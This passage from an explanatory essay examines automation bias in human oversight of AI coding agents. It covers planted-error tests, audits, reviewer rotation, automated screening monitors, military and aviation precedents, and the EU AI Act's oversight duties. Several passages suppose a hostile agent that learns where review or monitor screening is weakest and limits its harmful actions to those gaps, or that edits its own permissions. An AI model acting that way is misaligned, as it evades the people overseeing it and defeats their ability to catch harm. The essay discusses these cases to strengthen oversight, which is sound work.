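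Reporting results only for whole teams would reduce both problems, but the company would not know which developer needs a rest. It would also help if the company told developers that planted errors exist and promised not to use the results in pay or promotion decisions. Mitchell and colleagues leave the right balance to further research.

An agent cannot avoid planted errors if the company inserts them after the agent has finished its work. But if the agent learns which ones reviewers missed, it learns where the review is weakest, so the company should keep the results from the agent. Errors that are easy to invent may also be easy to catch, so the company should have someone search for errors that reviewers miss.

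Random audits can find real faults as well as measure how well the review works. The theory of inspection games suggests that they work best when the agent cannot tell which sessions the company will check. The auditor should read the log and form a view before reading the agent's summary or the first reviewer's reasons. Otherwise the audit may only repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

### Rotation, second reviewers and practice

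Rotating reviewers limits fatigue and replaces someone who has learned to trust the agent with someone who has not, like the open-source maintainer in the UK incident. However, a new reviewer knows less about the project and may miss a fault that depends on its history.

For rotation, the inventory cites a 1996 study of how moving tasks between people and automation affects monitoring. What an agent has learned about one developer's habits would be less useful with the next developer. Rotation doesn't help with weaknesses that all the developers share, such as not understanding the settings file.

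A second reviewer adds little unless they judge the case separately. Students who worked in pairs in Skitka's simulator did no better than those who worked alone. For remote biometric identification, the EU's AI Act requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and asylum.

A second reviewer can also have different incentives. The developer in the payment example wants the test repaired. Mitchell and colleagues would assign the approval decision to someone who does not benefit from it, and remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

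Practice without AI is meant to keep reviewers from losing the skills they need to recognise faults. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, compares this practice to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. It argues that institutions should require such practice and that reviewers should have to show they can override the system.

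Nobody seems to have measured how much practice a coding reviewer needs, or how much it raises their catch rate. The time required is easier to calculate, since half a day a week is a tenth of a developer's working time. Practice helps against both accidental and deliberate faults, because an agent cannot make its reviewer less skilled, even if it has information about that skill.

### Automated screening and routine approval

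Where a company puts an automated screen matters as much as how accurate it is. Suppose ten of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful, and the screen flags nine of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. If the company blocks everything the screen flags and asks a developer to review the rest, the developer has to find one harmful action among about 940. If the developer instead reviews only the flagged actions, nine of about 59 are harmful.

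The second arrangement makes much better use of the developer's attention, but the developer never sees the harmful actions that the screen misses. An agent that learned what the screen misses would limit its harmful actions to that kind. The developer should therefore also review a random sample of unflagged actions. A 5% sample gives each unflagged action only a one in 20 chance of review, so sampling is better for discovering a repeated problem than for stopping the first instance.

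Some developers of AI agents go further and let an automated monitor approve routine actions without a person. The case for this is strong because, in Anthropic's test, the classifier stopped most of the dangerous commands that people approved. Prompts also take time. A developer who spends an hour a day on 240 prompts uses an eighth of the working day, and gets little protection if they do not read them.

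Critics reply that this only moves the problem, because somebody has to oversee the monitor. That person also watches a system that is usually right, so they have the same reasons to stop checking. They see less of the agent's work than the developer did and may gradually lose the ability to judge it. The World Economic Forum article warns that approval is only a formality when the reviewer could no longer do the work unaided.

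Mitchell and colleagues also argue against the view that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn about them. Their argument is reasonable, but their evidence of current harm includes self-reports and a brain-activity study of people using language models, neither of which measures how well anyone reviews an agent's work.

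The critics are right about the monitor, but their argument barely supports routine approval. If skill comes from doing the work, clicking through 240 prompts preserves little of it. Developers lose the skill when they hand over the programming, even if they still approve each command.

Overseeing a monitor is also a different job from approving actions. The overseer can test the monitor with planted faults, look for patterns in what it misses and take an afternoon over a difficult case, rather than having to make a correct decision every 15 seconds. But this work takes time, and a company that saves an hour of approvals per developer and spends none of it on audits or practice will have the problem the critics describe.

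It makes sense to automate approval of routine actions that the company can reverse. A person should still approve changes to permissions or customer data, and any action that cannot be undone, with a monitor as an additional check. Many of those decisions depend on what the user meant, and Anthropic found that its classifier's errors often came from wrongly inferring consent. Relying on one monitor is also risky if the agent may be hostile, because an agent that finds a gap in the monitor can exploit it repeatedly.

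### How training, interface and organisation change reliance

Organisations can rely on similar technology to very different degrees. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two American missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can identify threats and fire at them without human input, and both have modes in which people make those decisions.

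Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile defence system. Critics said that operators' training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave operators more reason to trust it. In 2003 it was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq, which killed three people. In some of these, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required an operator's approval to fire, but the operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they approved attacks on wrongly identified targets.

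The Navy gave people a larger role in identifying targets. Several trained sailors could take part, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of an AEGIS ship, the USS *Vincennes*, had shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

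The comparison shows that training and doctrine can change how people use an approval step. It doesn't show which approach is safer, because Kahn and colleagues describe only a few accidents and give no error rate for either system. The Army also had a practical reason to prefer automation, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Independent evidence alone is not always enough, since the *Vincennes* crew had accurate information and misread it under stress.

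In the Tesla case from the CSET study, drivers often received new automated features through a software update, with written notes but no training or test. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, had been watching a film and ignored several alerts. After regulators linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and added more prominent alerts and more checks. Regulators opened an investigation into that update four months later. Like the word "Verify" in Skitka's simulator, extra warnings may do little for people who have learned to ignore them.

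The aviation cases concern the interface. Airbus aircraft have hard limits that prevent certain dangerous manoeuvres, while Boeing's soft limits warn the pilot but allow an override. Kahn and colleagues consider both approaches effective when manufacturers apply them consistently and explain them to pilots. Boeing communicated poorly about a new control system on the 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people. In the Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, a flood of alerts made it hard for the crew to recognise that the plane had stalled.

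A company can choose a hard or soft limit for each of an agent's powers. For example, a hard limit would block the agent from editing its own permissions at all, while a soft limit would warn the developer and allow them to approve the edit. A hard limit seems better for permissions, because a developer who wants to change them can edit the settings file by hand in a few seconds. Soft limits suit code edits, where useful and harmful changes can look alike and the developer often needs to approve them.

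### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. It requires companies that provide high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They argue that awareness is a weak standard and hard to enforce.

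A provider could treat the duty as an instruction to display a notice, but the experiments on warnings give little reason to expect a notice to help much. Some of the more promising measures, such as a lighter workload, may reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, and the article's wording does not clearly require such measures.

The duty also falls only on the provider, which controls the interface and instructions. The organisation using the system, called the deployer, controls workload, training and incentives, which can also contribute to automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could plausibly read Article 26 together with the article that sets out the provider's duty, so that deployers must also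 act on the causes they control.

Proving a violation would be difficult, because awareness is a state of mind and it is rarely possible to tell from one bad decision that bias caused it. Re-creating the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. The most practical evidence would be an expert's opinion on the working conditions, supported by records such as the time spent on each decision.

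Even an expert may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's, so the result fails this test. The overseer might still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not rely on a fixed percentage. If the overseer accepts the result, a court could not easily tell whether they deferred to the system or used their own judgement.

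A provider might also comply by encouraging overseers to doubt everything, which would lead them to reject more good outputs and harm the deployer and the people the decisions affect. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer technical standards that refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement would give the best evidence, but they expect regulators to find that too expensive, so they suggest an expert-approved checklist instead. They also argue that Article 14 already demands more than a notice, because it requires oversight to be *effective*.

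No court can have enforced this reading yet, because the duty does not apply until December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it applies from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

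Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment that postponed the duties "more cosmetic than real" and argues that it mainly bought time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas Laux and Ruschemeier think it demands too little about automation bias. The delay resolves neither objection, but it gives the standards bodies time to require tests of whether reviewers catch errors.

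The payment company may not have to meet that requirement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists hiring, exam scoring, credit decisions and safety components of critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. An agent that repairs payment software does not clearly belong to any of these, so the company would probably have to decide for itself whether its developers see the settings file before they read the agent's summary.
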